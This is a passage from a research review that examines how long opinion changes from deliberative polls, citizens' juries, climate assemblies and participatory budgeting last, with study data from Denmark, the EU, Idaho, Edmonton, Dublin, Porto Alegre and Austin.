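Participants answered seven factual questions each time. On average, 61% of their answers were correct at recruitment, 83% at the end of the weekend and 82% three months later, a retention share of 0.97. The share who knew that a euro member could be fined for running too large a deficit rose from 41% to 80% and then 82%. Knowledge fell noticeably after the weekend on only one question, whether Denmark could still set its own taxes, which 64%, then 83%, then 75% answered correctly. The campaign probably helped participants remember. Other Danes were learning too, and the share of the public who knew whether euro coins would have a national side rose from 49%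 to 76% between recruitment and the event.

Andersen and Hansen published detailed results for two opinions, one central to each side's case. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement that the euro would help Danish business was 72 at recruitment, 69 on arrival, 74 at the end of the weekend and 69 at follow-up. Average agreement that the euro would damage the welfare state was 35, 45, 43 and 39 at the same four points. Half of the eight-point rise in the welfare average between recruitment and the end of the weekend remained at follow-up. During the weekend, that average fell by only two points, too little to calculate a meaningful share retained.

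The strength of people's opinions changed much more than the averages did. The share who fully agreed or fully disagreed with the statement about welfare fell from 64% at recruitment to 43% at the end of the weekend, then rose to 57% three months later, so two thirds of the moderation had disappeared. Opponents of the euro, on both the left and the right, also moved closer together at the event and then moved apart again. Andersen and Hansen suggest that people at the event answered with the other participants' arguments in mind, and that this wore off after they went home.

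Forgetting alone cannot easily explain this pattern, because the knowledge lasted. Participants' return to the people they usually talked to fits better, as does the campaign, which could have kept the facts fresh while pushing people back towards firm positions. Andersen and Hansen also suggest that participants revised their opinions in light of the referendum result. Some may have sided with the majority, while others may have noticed that business and the welfare state were continuing as before.

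During the weekend, 4% of participants changed sides on business and 10% on welfare. Over the next three months, 6% changed sides on business and 13% on welfare. Andersen and Hansen conclude that the event did not make attitudes more stable, but they are comparing two days with three months that included a national campaign. The later figures are lower than the roughly 35% in Converse's data, though his interviews were further apart and Andersen and Hansen did not count moves to or from the middle. They also found less of the random switching that Converse described.

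Hansen and Normann Andersen question whether stability should be the aim at all, since people who keep weighing arguments will sometimes change their minds. In a later article, *How deliberation makes better citizens* (2007), they argue that participants became better at forming reasoned opinions. A participant could improve in this way and still change their mind about the euro between August and November.

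In a later online Danish poll about breast cancer screening, Jensen and Hansen (2021) found that people's answers to 11 of 14 questions were more stable between the later surveys than between the first two. This may be partly because screening is a less partisan subject than the euro.

### Europolis

At the end of May 2009, just before the European Parliament elections, 348 people from across the EU met near Brussels for three days to discuss climate change and immigration from outside the EU through interpreters. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) compares them with a separately recruited control group, which answered questions in April and August. The averages below are on scales from 0 to 10. Depending on the question, higher numbers mean a more favourable view of immigrants, greater willingness to put the climate before economic growth, or a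 belief that the problem is more serious. The retention shares are calculated from these averages, without subtracting the control group's change.

| Measure | April | Arrival | End | August | Controls, April and August | Retention from April | Retention from arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of immigrants | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.08, 5.10 | change too small | change too small |
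| Seriousness of immigration | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 5.60, 5.61 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| Climate before growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 5.56, 5.80 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Seriousness of climate change | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 7.49, 7.62 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Sanders describes the decline after the event as moderate, which is fair if change is measured from April, before participants received the briefing papers. But if it is measured from their arrival, almost nothing remained of the weekend's effect on whether to put the climate before growth, and they saw immigration as less serious in August than when they arrived.

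The control group also became more willing to put the climate first, by 0.24 points. Subtracting that change reduces participants' remaining gain from 0.45 to 0.21. Nobody surveyed the control group in May, so the correction depends on when its views changed. The share of the gain that participants kept is about 0.27 if the whole change came after the event and 0.39 if it came before. Sanders estimates a lasting effect of 0.37 points after adjusting for people's backgrounds and starting positions, which would put the share nearer a half.

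Smets and Isernia conclude in *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change* that participants changed their minds on more technical subjects, such as the climate and the EU, but that deliberation strengthened what people already believed about immigration. They tested this by measuring how closely specific opinions followed from general leanings, which they call predispositions. For immigration, the leaning was a person's overall hostility towards immigrants, and the opinions were about whether immigrants threatened the country's culture or economy.

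The averages support the part about technical subjects. Changes are given here in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. By the end of the event, participants' opinion of EU membership had improved by about 0.31 standard deviations, and their support for putting the climate first had risen by 0.26. Their fear that immigrants threatened the national culture had fallen by 0.16, and their fear for the economy by only 0.02. In August, participants still had all of their improvement in opinion of EU membership and about three quarters of their smaller change on the cultural threat. The type of subject thus seems to have affected how far people moved more than how much of the change they kept.

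The evidence that deliberation strengthened views on immigration is weaker. Smets and Isernia found that hostility predicted specific opinions more strongly among participants than in the control group. But in their statistical model, as they describe it, that difference refers to the April survey, before anyone had deliberated. Among participants, the link between hostility and fear of a cultural threat grew by about 0.06 from one survey to the next, with a standard error of 0.05, so it may not have strengthened at all. It is safer to conclude that general attitudes towards immigrants continued to shape participants' opinions than that deliberation reinforced them.

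Sanders also tested whether the changes arose because participants were unusual to begin with, or depended on what they had learned, the quality of their discussions, pressure from their group or arguments they had found helpful. None of these accounted for the results. In his analysis of participants alone, the number of possible causes with a significant effect was only about what chance would produce. He wonders whether participants had absorbed the outlook of the organisers, who tend to be liberal academics. By August participants felt more European and thought better of the EU, although the sessions had been about immigration and the climate. If Sanders is right, a lasting change may be an effect of the setting, so persistence alone does not show that people reached a considered judgement.

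### Idaho's energy poll

Hall and colleagues studied a much smaller event, held on a single day in Boise in April 2009. They had written to 2,000 residents of Idaho, and 61 people attended. All 61 heard a presentation and an expert panel, but only some received briefing papers or joined small-group discussions. Participants rated five energy options from −5 (strongly opposed) to +5 (strongly in favour) in a postal survey in January and again at the end of the event. About eight months later, 44 of them gave their views by telephone.

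Of the five averages, only the one for nuclear power changed significantly at the event, falling from 1.8 to 1.1. The 40 people who rated nuclear power again by telephone gave it an average of 1.2 both at the end of the event and eight months later, so the lower support seems to have lasted. Hall and colleagues do not give the January average for those 40, so a retention share cannot be calculated. Support for renewable energy fell from 4.4 to 3.8 after the event among the 36 people whose ratings could be compared.

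Many individuals changed their minds while the averages stayed the same. Hall and colleagues counted people who switched between support and opposition or moved into or out of a neutral position.

| Energy option | Changed between January and the end of the event (%) | Changed in the following eight months (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 30 | 39 |
| Hydropower | 24 | 17 |
| Nuclear power | 21 | 13 |
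| Conservation | 2 | 8 |
| Renewable energy | 5 | 5 |

The average rating of fossil fuels stayed close to zero throughout, even though 12 of the 31 people whose answers the researchers could compare changed position after the event. Seven of the 12 had become neutral, which may mean they moved by a single point.

Hall and colleagues conclude that taking part did not make attitudes more stable, because people changed about as much after the event as before it. But the second interval was more than twice as long as the first, so similar amounts of change could mean that opinions became slightly steadier. The follow-up was done by telephone, and an interviewer can draw out distinctions that a form does not record. Nearly three in ten people wanted to rate coal, oil and gas separately.

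The interviews suggest why one day had so little influence. Twenty people said they had learned something without changing their preferences, and 12 said they had changed at least one. One man arrived thinking nuclear power could meet all of Idaho's needs and left convinced that no single source could. Others relied on their own experience. One had spent about $15,000 on solar equipment and felt strongly about solar power. Another had halved his energy costs and still insisted that conservation "doesn't pay", whatever the experts had told him.

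### Comparing the four polls

Participants in Kaposvár changed their answers at the event on five of the six questions about the EU, but on only one of the seven about the market economy. Lengyel and colleagues think people had no settled view of something as distant and abstract as European integration. Most of those changes had disappeared a year later, but Europolis participants still held their more favourable opinion of the EU after two months. In Idaho, the steadiest opinions were about renewable energy, which nearly everyone already favoured. Unsettled opinions seem to change more easily during an event, but the new opinions may not last.

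The samples are too small to show exactly how much of the change lasted. If 40% of people switch their answers for no systematic reason, the margin of error on a change among 90 participants is about 13 points. In Kaposvár, support for helping everyone in need was 6 points above its starting level after a year. The true remaining gain could be zero or almost 20 points, and the retention share could be anything up to about 0.7. For comparisons with a control group of similar size, the margin is nearly 19 points, so the Hungarian researchers could have missed a lasting effect of 10 or even 15 points on a particular question. With 40 people, as in Idaho, the margin for a single group is about 20 points.

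Dropout was a minor problem in Denmark, where only nine people were missing from the follow-up. In Kaposvár 18 were missing, but even if all of them had supported benefits for everyone in need a year later, total support would have been 66% instead of 59%, still far below the 80% at the end of the weekend. In Idaho, 13 of the 17 people who had received the full programme agreed to a telephone interview, compared with 8 of the 15 who had only heard the presentation and the panel, so the follow-up overrepresented people who had taken a larger part in the event. Europolis lost many more people from its control group, where only 729 of 1,300 answered in August. If those who stayed were more interested in politics than those who left, their answers may not show how the public's views changed that summer.

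Intervening events are harder to account for. The financial crisis may have affected participants in Kaposvár differently from the control group. Participants who had decided at the event that people should find their own jobs had a reason to reconsider when jobs disappeared. The 2020 campaign may have had a similarly uneven effect in America in One Room. The Danish follow-up had no control group, so researchers cannot separate the effects of the campaign, the referendum result and the passage of time. Europolis participants also lived through an election, but so did the control group.

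The table puts the four polls side by side. The shares that lasted are not directly comparable, because the researchers measured different things.

| Poll | Length | Delay | Participants surveyed again | Controls at follow-up | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2000 | A weekend | 3 months | 355 of 364 | None | Nearly all of the knowledge gained; about half of an 8-point change on welfare; a third of the moderation on that question |
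| Kaposvár, 2008 | A weekend | About 14 months | 90 of 108 | 96 | Significant changes on 10 of 20 questions at the end and on 5 a year later, with 2 lasting effects credited to the event |
| Europolis, 2009 | 3 days | About 2 months | At least 333 of 348 | 729 of 1,300 | Between 0.5 and 0.9 of the three larger changes since April, before subtracting the controls' change |
| Idaho, 2009 | 1 day | About 8 months | 44 of 61 | Not reported | Apparently the fall in support for nuclear power, the only significant change in an average at the event |

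## Citizens' juries, panels and assemblies months later

Members of juries, panels and assemblies usually spend longer on a question than participants in a deliberative poll, and some advise a government that has promised to consider their recommendations. One would expect people who put that much work into a view to keep it.

### Edmonton's panel on energy and climate

Edmonton is in Alberta, a Canadian province whose economy depends on oil and gas. In 2012 a university-led group and the city's environment office recruited 66 residents by random telephone dialling, with quotas for characteristics such as age, education and views on climate change. They met for 42 hours over six Saturdays between October and December, and 55 were still there on the last day. These 55 voted on policy statements and drafted recommendations. Eight volunteers then met five more times to write out the reasons,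 and twice sent drafts to the whole panel. The city had promised to consider the report, which reached a council committee in April 2013.

Boulianne and colleagues surveyed members before the first meeting, on the last day and about six months later, when they also polled a random sample of residents. Everyone rated five city policies on a four-point scale, with 4 meaning strong agreement. Between 40 and 49 members answered each question each time. The table gives the average ratings and the retention shares calculated from them.

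| Policy | Before | Last day | Six months later | Residents' poll | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-efficient buildings | 3.80 | 3.69 | 3.63 | 3.36 | change too small |
| Renewable energy | 3.69 | 3.40 | 3.37 | 3.26 | 1.10 |
| Energy-efficient travel | 3.57 | 3.29 | 3.22 | 3.27 | 1.25 |
| Lower greenhouse gas emissions | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.31 | 3.22 | no change at event |
| Denser building, less expansion | 3.13 | 3.24 | 3.20 | 2.89 | change too small |

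Support for renewable energy and for energy-efficient travel (public transport, cycling and walking) fell by nearly 0.3 points and stayed down, as if about three in ten members had moved down one step on the scale. Few members rejected either policy, and those whose support fell had mostly gone from agreeing strongly to just agreeing. Boulianne and colleagues attribute this change to learning about the trade-offs.

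The evidence for even these two changes is thin. A fall as large as the one for renewable energy would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The fall for travel just missed the usual 5% threshold on the last day and narrowly met it six months later. With five policies to test, there is almost a one in four chance that at least one will meet the threshold when nothing has changed. Boulianne and colleagues also compared the averages as if different people had answered each time. Comparing each member's answers with their own earlier ones would normally be more sensitive, and would show how many people had switched. The ratings of both policies were more spread out six months later than on the last day, so some members probably changed their ratings after they went home, in directions that cancelled out.

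On renewable energy, travel and emissions, the panel's average moved close to that of the general public. Boulianne and colleagues suggest that members arrived more enthusiastic than most residents, lost some of that enthusiasm as they learned more, and then went home to friends who were already sceptical. If so, returning to ordinary life would have preserved the effects of deliberation, although it is expected to undo them.

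Another possible explanation is that people who agree to spend six Saturdays on climate policy are unusually keen when they sign up. Members who start near the top of a scale have little room to rise, and some would have become less keen even without attending. The average on emissions did not change during the panel, and its fall afterwards was small enough to be due to chance. Boulianne and colleagues polled the public only once, so they cannot tell whether other residents had also become less keen since the autumn. They acknowledge both problems, which a control group of people who volunteered but did not attend would have addressed.

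Building more densely was the least popular of the five policies. In February 2013, 28 neighbourhood associations asked the council to stop letting owners split residential lots to build more duplexes. The panel's support still held at 3.2. Boulianne and colleagues credit deliberation with giving an unpopular idea a fair hearing, but members had favoured it almost as much before they deliberated, so the result is better evidence that they could keep a view while others campaigned against it.

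The panel ranked efficient buildings first and density last of the five policies every time, but the order of the middle three changed. Emissions rose from fourth place to second on the last day, only because support for two other policies had dropped, and was third six months later. The gaps between the middle three were too small for these changes to mean much, so the panel's exact ranking was not a reliable guide for the city.

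### Dublin's jury on waste incineration

Boulianne and colleagues contrast Edmonton with a one-day citizens' jury in Ireland, but the jury's results do not support their description of its effects as temporary. French and Laver held the jury in Dublin on a Sunday in November 2003 to consider whether Ireland should burn household waste and whether the city should build an incinerator in the Ringsend district. They invited 221 people who had already answered a national election survey, and 49 came, along with seven extra residents of Ringsend. The jurors were better educated than other Dubliners, but the two groups had held much the same views on incineration that summer.

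Jurors rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7 that morning and again in the evening. Their average agreement that incinerators are essential to managing waste fell from 4.31 to 1.89, and that one should be built in Ringsend from 3.69 to 1.65. In June 2004 the researchers surveyed the jurors again, with the other Dubliners in the election study as a control group. Jurors had moved back by 0.85 points on the first statement and 0.56 on the second, which gives retention shares of about 0.65 and 0.73.

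The control group remained about 1.7 points more favourable to incineration than the jurors on both statements, though the two groups had been within 0.3 points of each other the summer before the event. The jurors had moved partway back towards their original views, and this shift was statistically significant, which may be why later reviewers remember the study as one in which the effect faded. But most of the change lasted, and few follow-ups of any kind have found a lasting effect as large.

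It is much less clear that the jurors' new opinion deserved to last. Dublin City Council, which wanted the incinerator, boycotted the event because its officials did not think they could win. A former mayor agreed at the last minute to present the official case, and the organisers had to go to the Netherlands to find a technical expert willing to defend modern incinerators. The opponents spoke with urgency about untrustworthy companies, wasteful consumption and future generations, while the other side talked drily about emission standards. The jury unanimously rejected both proposals. Jurors learned some facts, but those who learned more did not change their minds more, and the imbalance between the speakers seems to have driven the result. This suggests that an opinion can last without being the product of considered judgement.

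### Length, joint writing and a real decision-maker

Boulianne and colleagues suggest that Edmonton's results lasted because the panel was long and its members wrote a report. If Dublin's results also lasted, there is less difference between the two to explain. The Dublin jurors had about nine hours, including lunch, and kept roughly two thirds of a much larger change than Edmonton's. So a change can last without a long process. It can also last without a promise from a decision-maker, since the organisers had told jurors that they could not guarantee official attention to the verdict. The jurors may still have hoped to influence a live political dispute, so Dublin doesn't show what happens when nothing is at stake.

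Both groups did have to reach a joint conclusion, which might commit people to a view. The experiment usually cited for the effect of writing a joint statement, Strandberg and Grönlund's *Online Deliberation and Its Outcome* (2012), is weak evidence for this. It was an online pilot with 79 participants, two hours of discussion and many technical problems, and the researchers themselves describe its effects as somewhat modest. The contrast between the groups that wrote a statement and those that only voted is also weaker than it sounds. If the writers had moved by five points and the voters by four, the first change could be statistically significant and the second not, even though the two groups had behaved almost identically.

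A larger experiment had a contrary result. Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010), in *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power*, brought 135 Finns together in November 2006 to discuss whether the country should build a sixth nuclear power plant. Participants read the same kind of briefing, heard an expert panel and talked in 12 small groups. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups that took a secret ballot or groups that wrote a common statement, with six groups of each type. They found no systematic difference between the two methods in how opinions changed or in the social pressure participants experienced, though people in the writing groups learned more.

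These experiments measure how far people's views shift during an event. Writing a text together could still affect how long people keep their new views, for example because the extra knowledge helps or because they do not like to contradict a text they helped write. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to write or vote, then survey both groups again months later.

Edmonton and Dublin also each covered a single field of policy, as did the America in One Room climate poll, whose effects lasted better than those of the 2019 edition. Focusing on one subject may therefore explain lasting effects better than the number of hours does, although Idaho's one-day energy poll also had a single subject and changed very little in the first place.

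### National climate assemblies

National climate assemblies are larger and longer than either of these juries. *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy*, a 2025 briefing from the British research centre CAST, describes their impacts as still not fully understood. Few researchers have examined what members think a year or two later.

Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to advise on how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Its 108 members met over six weekends from January to May 2020, with the later sessions held online because of the pandemic. In *After Climate Assembly UK*, Elstub, Carrick and Allan report two follow-up surveys, which they call among the first of their kind. In April 2021, 75 members gave usable answers, and in September 2022, 62 did.

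At the start of the assembly, 46% of members who answered were very concerned about climate change. This rose to 56% at the end, 72% a year later and 74% in September 2022. The retention share is about 2.5, because concern rose more after the assembly than during it. Polls of the British public showed almost no change, with 52% very concerned in July 2019 and 54% in July 2022, so a shift in public opinion cannot easily explain the rise among members.

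Dropouts are a more serious worry. Involve's *Annexes* to the briefing show that the people who answered later were older and more likely to live in the countryside, and that those who answered in 2022 were also better educated. They had not been more concerned at the start, when 44 or 45% were very concerned. But members whose interest in the climate had grown since the assembly may have been more willing to fill in another survey about it, and comparing starting points cannot rule that out.

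The share of members who were not very or not at all concerned ended up about where it started. It fell from about 12% at the start to 8% by the end of the assembly, then returned to almost 12% in September 2022. That is only about seven people, so the return may be chance. But the rise in strong concern came from the "fairly concerned" group, which shrank from 43% to 15%, and there is no sign that the assembly permanently won over the sceptics.

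By the end of the assembly, more members believed that they had a say in what Parliament does and that the British system works fairly well, but the shares holding each belief later fell almost to their starting levels. Members also became less confident that their recommendations would influence the government. Unlike concern about the climate, these beliefs depend on how politicians behave after the assembly, so members may have been responding to what politicians did.

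None of this shows whether members still agreed with their own recommendations, since two people can be equally worried about the climate and disagree about taxing flights. In 2021, Elstub and colleagues asked members how much taking part had changed their views on policy. Between 78 and 89% reported a small or significant change on subjects such as home heating, travel and food. They were relying on memory, and their answers don't show which way their views had moved or whether they had since moved back.

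Scotland's assembly provides even less evidence. According to the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, members delivered their recommendations in June 2021 and met once more in February 2022 to discuss the official response. Their support for particular climate actions had generally increased during the main assembly. But only 73 of the roughly 106 members came to the last meeting, and 70% of those answered the survey, so the results cover about half the assembly. The Scottish Government advises caution with them, which is sensible because the members who returned were probably the most committed.

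### Whether another jury would agree

Even if jurors never changed their opinions, another jury might have reached a different verdict. A public body that acts on a jury's advice, or a developer that trains a model on it, needs to know that the advice reflects more than which jurors were selected.

Some disagreement between juries is unavoidable because they are small. Suppose 60% of a population would support a recommendation after hearing the evidence. A random jury of 25 would have a majority for it about 85% of the time, so two such juries would reach the same verdict about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). If they voted on ten separate recommendations with this level of support, they would agree on all ten only about one time in twenty. Two assemblies of 101 members would agree on a single recommendation about 96% of the time. If underlying support were 55%, two juries would agree 57%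 of the time and two assemblies 74%. At 80% support, even two juries would practically always agree. A recommendation that passed narrowly in a small jury is therefore weak evidence of what the public would want, however firmly the jury's members stand by it.

The calculation assumes that jurors make up their minds independently, but real jurors do not, because an eloquent witness can sway all of them at once. If Dublin's officials had turned up and argued well, a jury drawn from the same list could have been divided or in favour. Two juries can disagree simply because they heard different witnesses, and adding more jurors does not reduce that risk.

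The Finnish researchers ran their experiment on nuclear power twice, first face to face and then online, and *The challenge of deliberative democracy online* reports "considerable resemblance" between the two outcomes. This is encouraging, particularly as the setting had changed. But the comparison concerns effects on participants' knowledge and opinions, a looser standard than agreement on the verdict, because two groups can both become five points more favourable to a power plant and still end up on opposite sides of 50%.

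In a Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 American voters spend four or five days studying a measure on an upcoming ballot, then write a page of findings and arguments for other voters. *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes* (Knobloch and Gastil, 2021) compares fifteen reviews held between 2010 and 2018, on subjects from marijuana to rent control. Because the reviews covered different measures, the data can show whether the process works similarly in different places, but not whether two panels would judge the same measure alike.

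The Finnish event of 2006 would be a good model for a proper test, because its 12 groups had the same reading and experts and each reached its own decision. Researchers could give every group the same list of draft recommendations and count how many groups adopted each one. They could also give half of the groups different witnesses to see how much the choice of witnesses mattered.

### Whether people notice that they have changed their minds

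Surveying people before, after and months later is expensive, and many organisers ask participants at the end whether their views have changed. The Finnish organisers did both at the nuclear power event and at a two-day event on immigration in 2012, which had 207 participants. The changes participants reported can therefore be compared with their survey answers.

About 78% of participants at the first event disagreed that their position on nuclear power had changed, and 72% at the second said the same about immigration. Yet these participants had switched sides on an average of 1.8 of the eight questions about nuclear power and 1.9 of the 14 about immigration. Those who thought they had changed had switched on an average of 2.8 and 3.1, respectively. The correlation between reported change and the number of switches was only about 0.2 at both events, and at the nuclear event it disappeared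 under a method less sensitive to a few unusual answers.

Participants were worst at noticing that they had become more extreme. At both events, those who reported no change had moved further towards their own end of the scale than those who reported a change. This may be partly a matter of language, since someone who arrives mildly opposed to nuclear power and leaves strongly opposed can reasonably say that they hold the same position more firmly.

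Some of the other mismatches may reflect ordinary response instability, which is not a failure of self-knowledge either. A participant who switched sides on two of eight questions for no lasting reason had not changed their mind, and was right to say so. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how little people know about their own opinions. Relying on their reports is still a problem, because the reports do not track the answers that researchers want to explain.

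The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. At the nuclear event, 22% agreed that their position on nuclear power had changed, but 45% agreed that their views on energy policy had. Climate Assembly UK's much higher figures came from a question about how far, if at all, taking part had changed members' views, a wording that more or less prompts people to find some effect after six weekends of work. Knobloch and Gastil also relied on participants' own reports of opinion change. They found that how participants judged the discussion was strongly linked to their satisfaction and sense of having learned, but more weakly to reported changes of opinion, though unreliable reports alone could produce a weaker link.

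Recall is even less suitable for measuring persistence. A participant who changed their mind at an assembly and then drifted back may report no change, which is correct overall but hides both shifts. Another may remember being persuaded and not notice that the effect has worn off. The rise in concern among Climate Assembly UK's members is more credible than their reported changes of view on heating or food, because Elstub and colleagues asked about concern in the same words from the first weekend. If they had also repeated questions about a dozen of the assembly's recommendations, they would know whether members still supported them.

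## Participatory budgeting priorities from year to year

Organisers of participatory budgeting usually repeat their question every year, unlike most organisers of citizens' assemblies. But they ask whoever turns up, and the list of projects changes. The results can show whether a city's priorities are stable but not whether any one resident's are, because organisers publish totals and don't follow individual voters from year to year.

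Total support for housing can stay the same from year to year even as returning voters lose interest in it, if enough newcomers favour it. Repeated choices also do not prove that residents' values are lasting, since they may vote for a clinic every year only because it has not been built.

### Porto Alegre, 1997 to 2016

The longest record comes from Porto Alegre, where participatory budgeting began. The city held assemblies in 16 regions, and in 17 from 2007. Each participant voted for four themes from a list, and the city combined the votes into a ranking for each region. In *Uma análise das prioridades sociais dos participantes do Orçamento Participativo*, Pinheiro (2021) collected every region's top four themes from 1997 to 2016, except for 2000 and 2013, which have no data. He sorted these 1,188 priorities into eight broad themes.

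By his count, housing and urban development accounted for 31.2% of them, health 17.7%, education 17.4%, transport 12.3% and social assistance 10.5%. *As prioridades sociais do Orçamento Participativo em Porto Alegre*, by Pinheiro and Marquetti, repeats these totals in a short summary.

Health's second place appears to be a mistake. Pinheiro gives separate tables for the regions' first, second, third and fourth choices. In these, health appears 165 times, against 210 in his totals, and social assistance appears 170 times, against 125. Both differences are 45, the number of times regions put social assistance second, so he seems to have counted those choices under health. The other six themes add up correctly. With the error corrected, education is second with 17.4%, followed by social assistance with 14.3% and health with 13.9%.

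The table gives each theme's share of the priorities in five periods, calculated from Pinheiro's yearly figures after this correction.

| Theme (% of priorities) | 1997–99 | 2001–04 | 2005–08 | 2009–12 | 2014–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban development | 38 | 32 | 31 | 28 | 29 |
| Education | 15 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| Social assistance | 7 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Health | 13 | 12 | 11 | 18 | 15 |
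| Transport | 18 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Culture | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Economic development and sport | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Housing came first in all 18 years, although in the uncorrected figures it tied with health in 2010 and finished one behind it in 2016. The order below it changed a good deal. Transport, which mostly meant paving roads, was second in 1997 with 16 of 64 priorities but had only 5 of 68 by 2016. Culture had at most four in any year up to 2012, then 10 in 2014 and 14 in 2015, when it came second, before falling back to 8. A few well-organised groups might have caused this sudden rise, but Pinheiro does not explain it.

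Housing leads partly because of how Pinheiro defined the categories. The housing theme also includes sanitation and urban and environmental planning, and a region could choose more than one item from it. In 1997 it filled 29 places in 16 regions, so at least 13 of those were repeat choices by the same region. If Pinheiro had merged health and social assistance into one theme, that theme would have beaten housing in six of the last seven years on record. A broad category is likely to stay on top for a long time, even if people's priorities within it change.

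The totals, and therefore the shares in the table, also don't show how each region ranked its top four themes. In 2005 only one region put housing and urban development first, and 11 put it fourth. In 2006, 12 regions put it first and three put it fourth, but its total only rose from 19 to 21. Such a large reversal in a single year looks more like a change in the list, the voting or the record-keeping than a change in priorities across the city. The change lasted, with between 7 and 13 regions putting the theme first in every later year on record.

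### A stable value or an unmet need

Housing may have remained the top priority because regions were still waiting for it. The city's delivery record offers a rough test of this explanation. Müller and Fedozzi (2024), in *Democratização e desdemocratização na metrópole de Porto Alegre*, report that the government carried out about 96% of the demands approved up to 2000, 75% of those from 2001 to 2004, and 36% of those from 2005 to 2008. If the explanation is right, demand for housing should have been weakest in the 1990s and grown as the backlog grew.

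The evidence is mixed on whether the backlog led people to give housing higher priority. Housing's share of all priorities fell while the backlog was growing. But regions put housing first 23% of the time up to 2005 and 57% of the time afterwards, as one would expect if people were tired of waiting. The jump in 2006 is too abrupt to be explained by a backlog that had been building for years. Müller and Fedozzi's delivery rates also cover all demands together, so housing demands may have been met at a higher or lower rate than the rest.

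High delivery rates don't mean that people's needs were met, either. A city can build every housing project it approves and still leave most families who need a home without one, because it approves only what it can afford. Assembly participants were also more likely to be in need than residents overall. In 2002, 43% of participants in the regional assemblies had family incomes of no more than two minimum wages, compared with 23% of the city's household heads in the 2000 census.

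Transport's decline is just as ambiguous. Residents may have come to care less about roads, or the city may have paved the worst ones, after which the people who lived on them stopped coming. The participants did change over the years. Women made up 47% of them in 1993 and 61% in 2012. Attendance peaked at about 17,000 in 2002, fell until 2006 and had almost recovered by 2012, when it was only about 1.2% of the population.

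A better test would compare regions that had just received a housing project with regions still waiting for one. If the first group ranked housing lower the next year than the second, the votes would reflect current need. If both still ranked it first, a lasting value would be more plausible. Without that comparison, the most reasonable reading is that poor residents kept wanting decent housing and the city never had enough to offer. The distinction between need and lasting value could also matter for AI principles, since someone who ranks honesty first because chatbots keep misleading them may rank it lower once the chatbots stop.

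### How the process weakened

Housing remained the top priority while participatory budgeting was losing its power. Müller and Fedozzi date the start of the crisis to 2002, when the city's finances went into deficit. The share of works left undone had already risen from 5% in 1999 to 20% in 2001, and reached 33% in 2003. The Workers' Party, which had introduced participatory budgeting, lost the 2004 election after 16 years in office.

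The new mayor, José Fogaça, kept the process, as he had promised, but moved it from the mayor's office to one of more than 20 municipal departments. His government put much of its energy into a parallel programme of local partnerships. Pinheiro notes that open demands rose from 963 in 2004 to 1,532 under Fogaça. In 2017 another mayor, Nelson Marchezan, suspended the assemblies for the first time since 1989. He cited a lack of money and a municipal study that found 2,395 of the 9,268 demands made since 1990 still outstanding. The assemblies resumed in 2019 but did not choose new priorities.

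A stable ranking doesn't show that a process is healthy. Housing came first every year from 2005 to 2008, while the government carried out about a third of what participants had approved. The process's decline may even have made the results steadier. From 2007, members of the council that oversees the budget process could stand for re-election indefinitely, and by 2008 more than half had served before. In a 2009 survey that Pinheiro cites, 39% of council members knew the rules of the process, compared with 1.3% of ordinary participants. If the same experienced people run the meetings every year, the same priorities may keep winning for reasons that have little to do with the wider public.

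### Austin before and after the killing of George Floyd

Priorities in Porto Alegre mostly changed over years, but in Austin, Texas, they seemed to change within days, during an online budgeting exercise that opened on 1 May 2020. Gelauff and Goel (2023) designed the exercise with the city and describe it in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout*. Its results were advisory. Residents moved money between 11 public services in steps of $250,000. They could not cut any service by more than 5%, and the total had to stay the same, so any increase for one service had to come from others. They also said whether they would accept a higher property tax and higher fees in nine service areas.

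On 25 May police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. Daily use of the site rose from fewer than 100 people before then to more than 1,000 between 31 May and 6 June. The site had received 37,006 responses by the end of June. The table compares the first four weeks with the days after the killing, and with a second exercise in 2021.

| Opinion (% of respondents) | 1–29 May 2020 | 29 May–6 June 2020 | 2021 |
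|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the police budget | 43 | 93 | 45 |
| Raise the police budget | 22 | 3 | 41 |
| Raise the property tax | 41 | 52 | 28 |

(Gelauff and Goel give the second figure in the first column as 22% in one place and 26% in another.)

Support for increases fell for all of the fees, from 67% to 40% for renting city facilities, but the ranking of the fees changed much less. Increases in golf fees and in charges for fire permits and inspections were the most acceptable before and after the killing and again in 2021, while increases in ambulance fees were always the least acceptable. People seem to have firmly preferred charging golfers more to charging patients more, even as their overall support for higher fees changed. Gelauff and Goel report only the top and bottom of the ranking, so the order in the middle may have been less stable.

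### Changed opinions or different people

The jump from 43% to 93% could mean that residents changed their minds, or that people who already wanted to cut the police budget now had a reason to take part. Gelauff and Goel first checked for fraud. The written comments and technical data were too varied to come from a few people voting many times, and they traced 95% of the responses to Texas and 70% to Austin.

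Gelauff and Goel then found that the share of respondents aged 18 to 24 had risen from 3% to 30%, and the share who rented their homes from 36% to 66%. Younger people were keener on cutting the police budget, so the change in age alone would have raised support. To correct for such changes, they reweighted the answers to match the census, counting each member of an overrepresented group for less and each member of an underrepresented group for more. The shift remained whether they reweighted by age, home ownership or race.

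Reweighting can't settle the question, though, because it works only if the 22-year-olds who answered in June had the same opinions as other 22-year-olds in Austin. One tweet about the exercise was shared 700 times, and many of those who answered probably did so because of the protests, a motive that weighting by census categories can't correct for.

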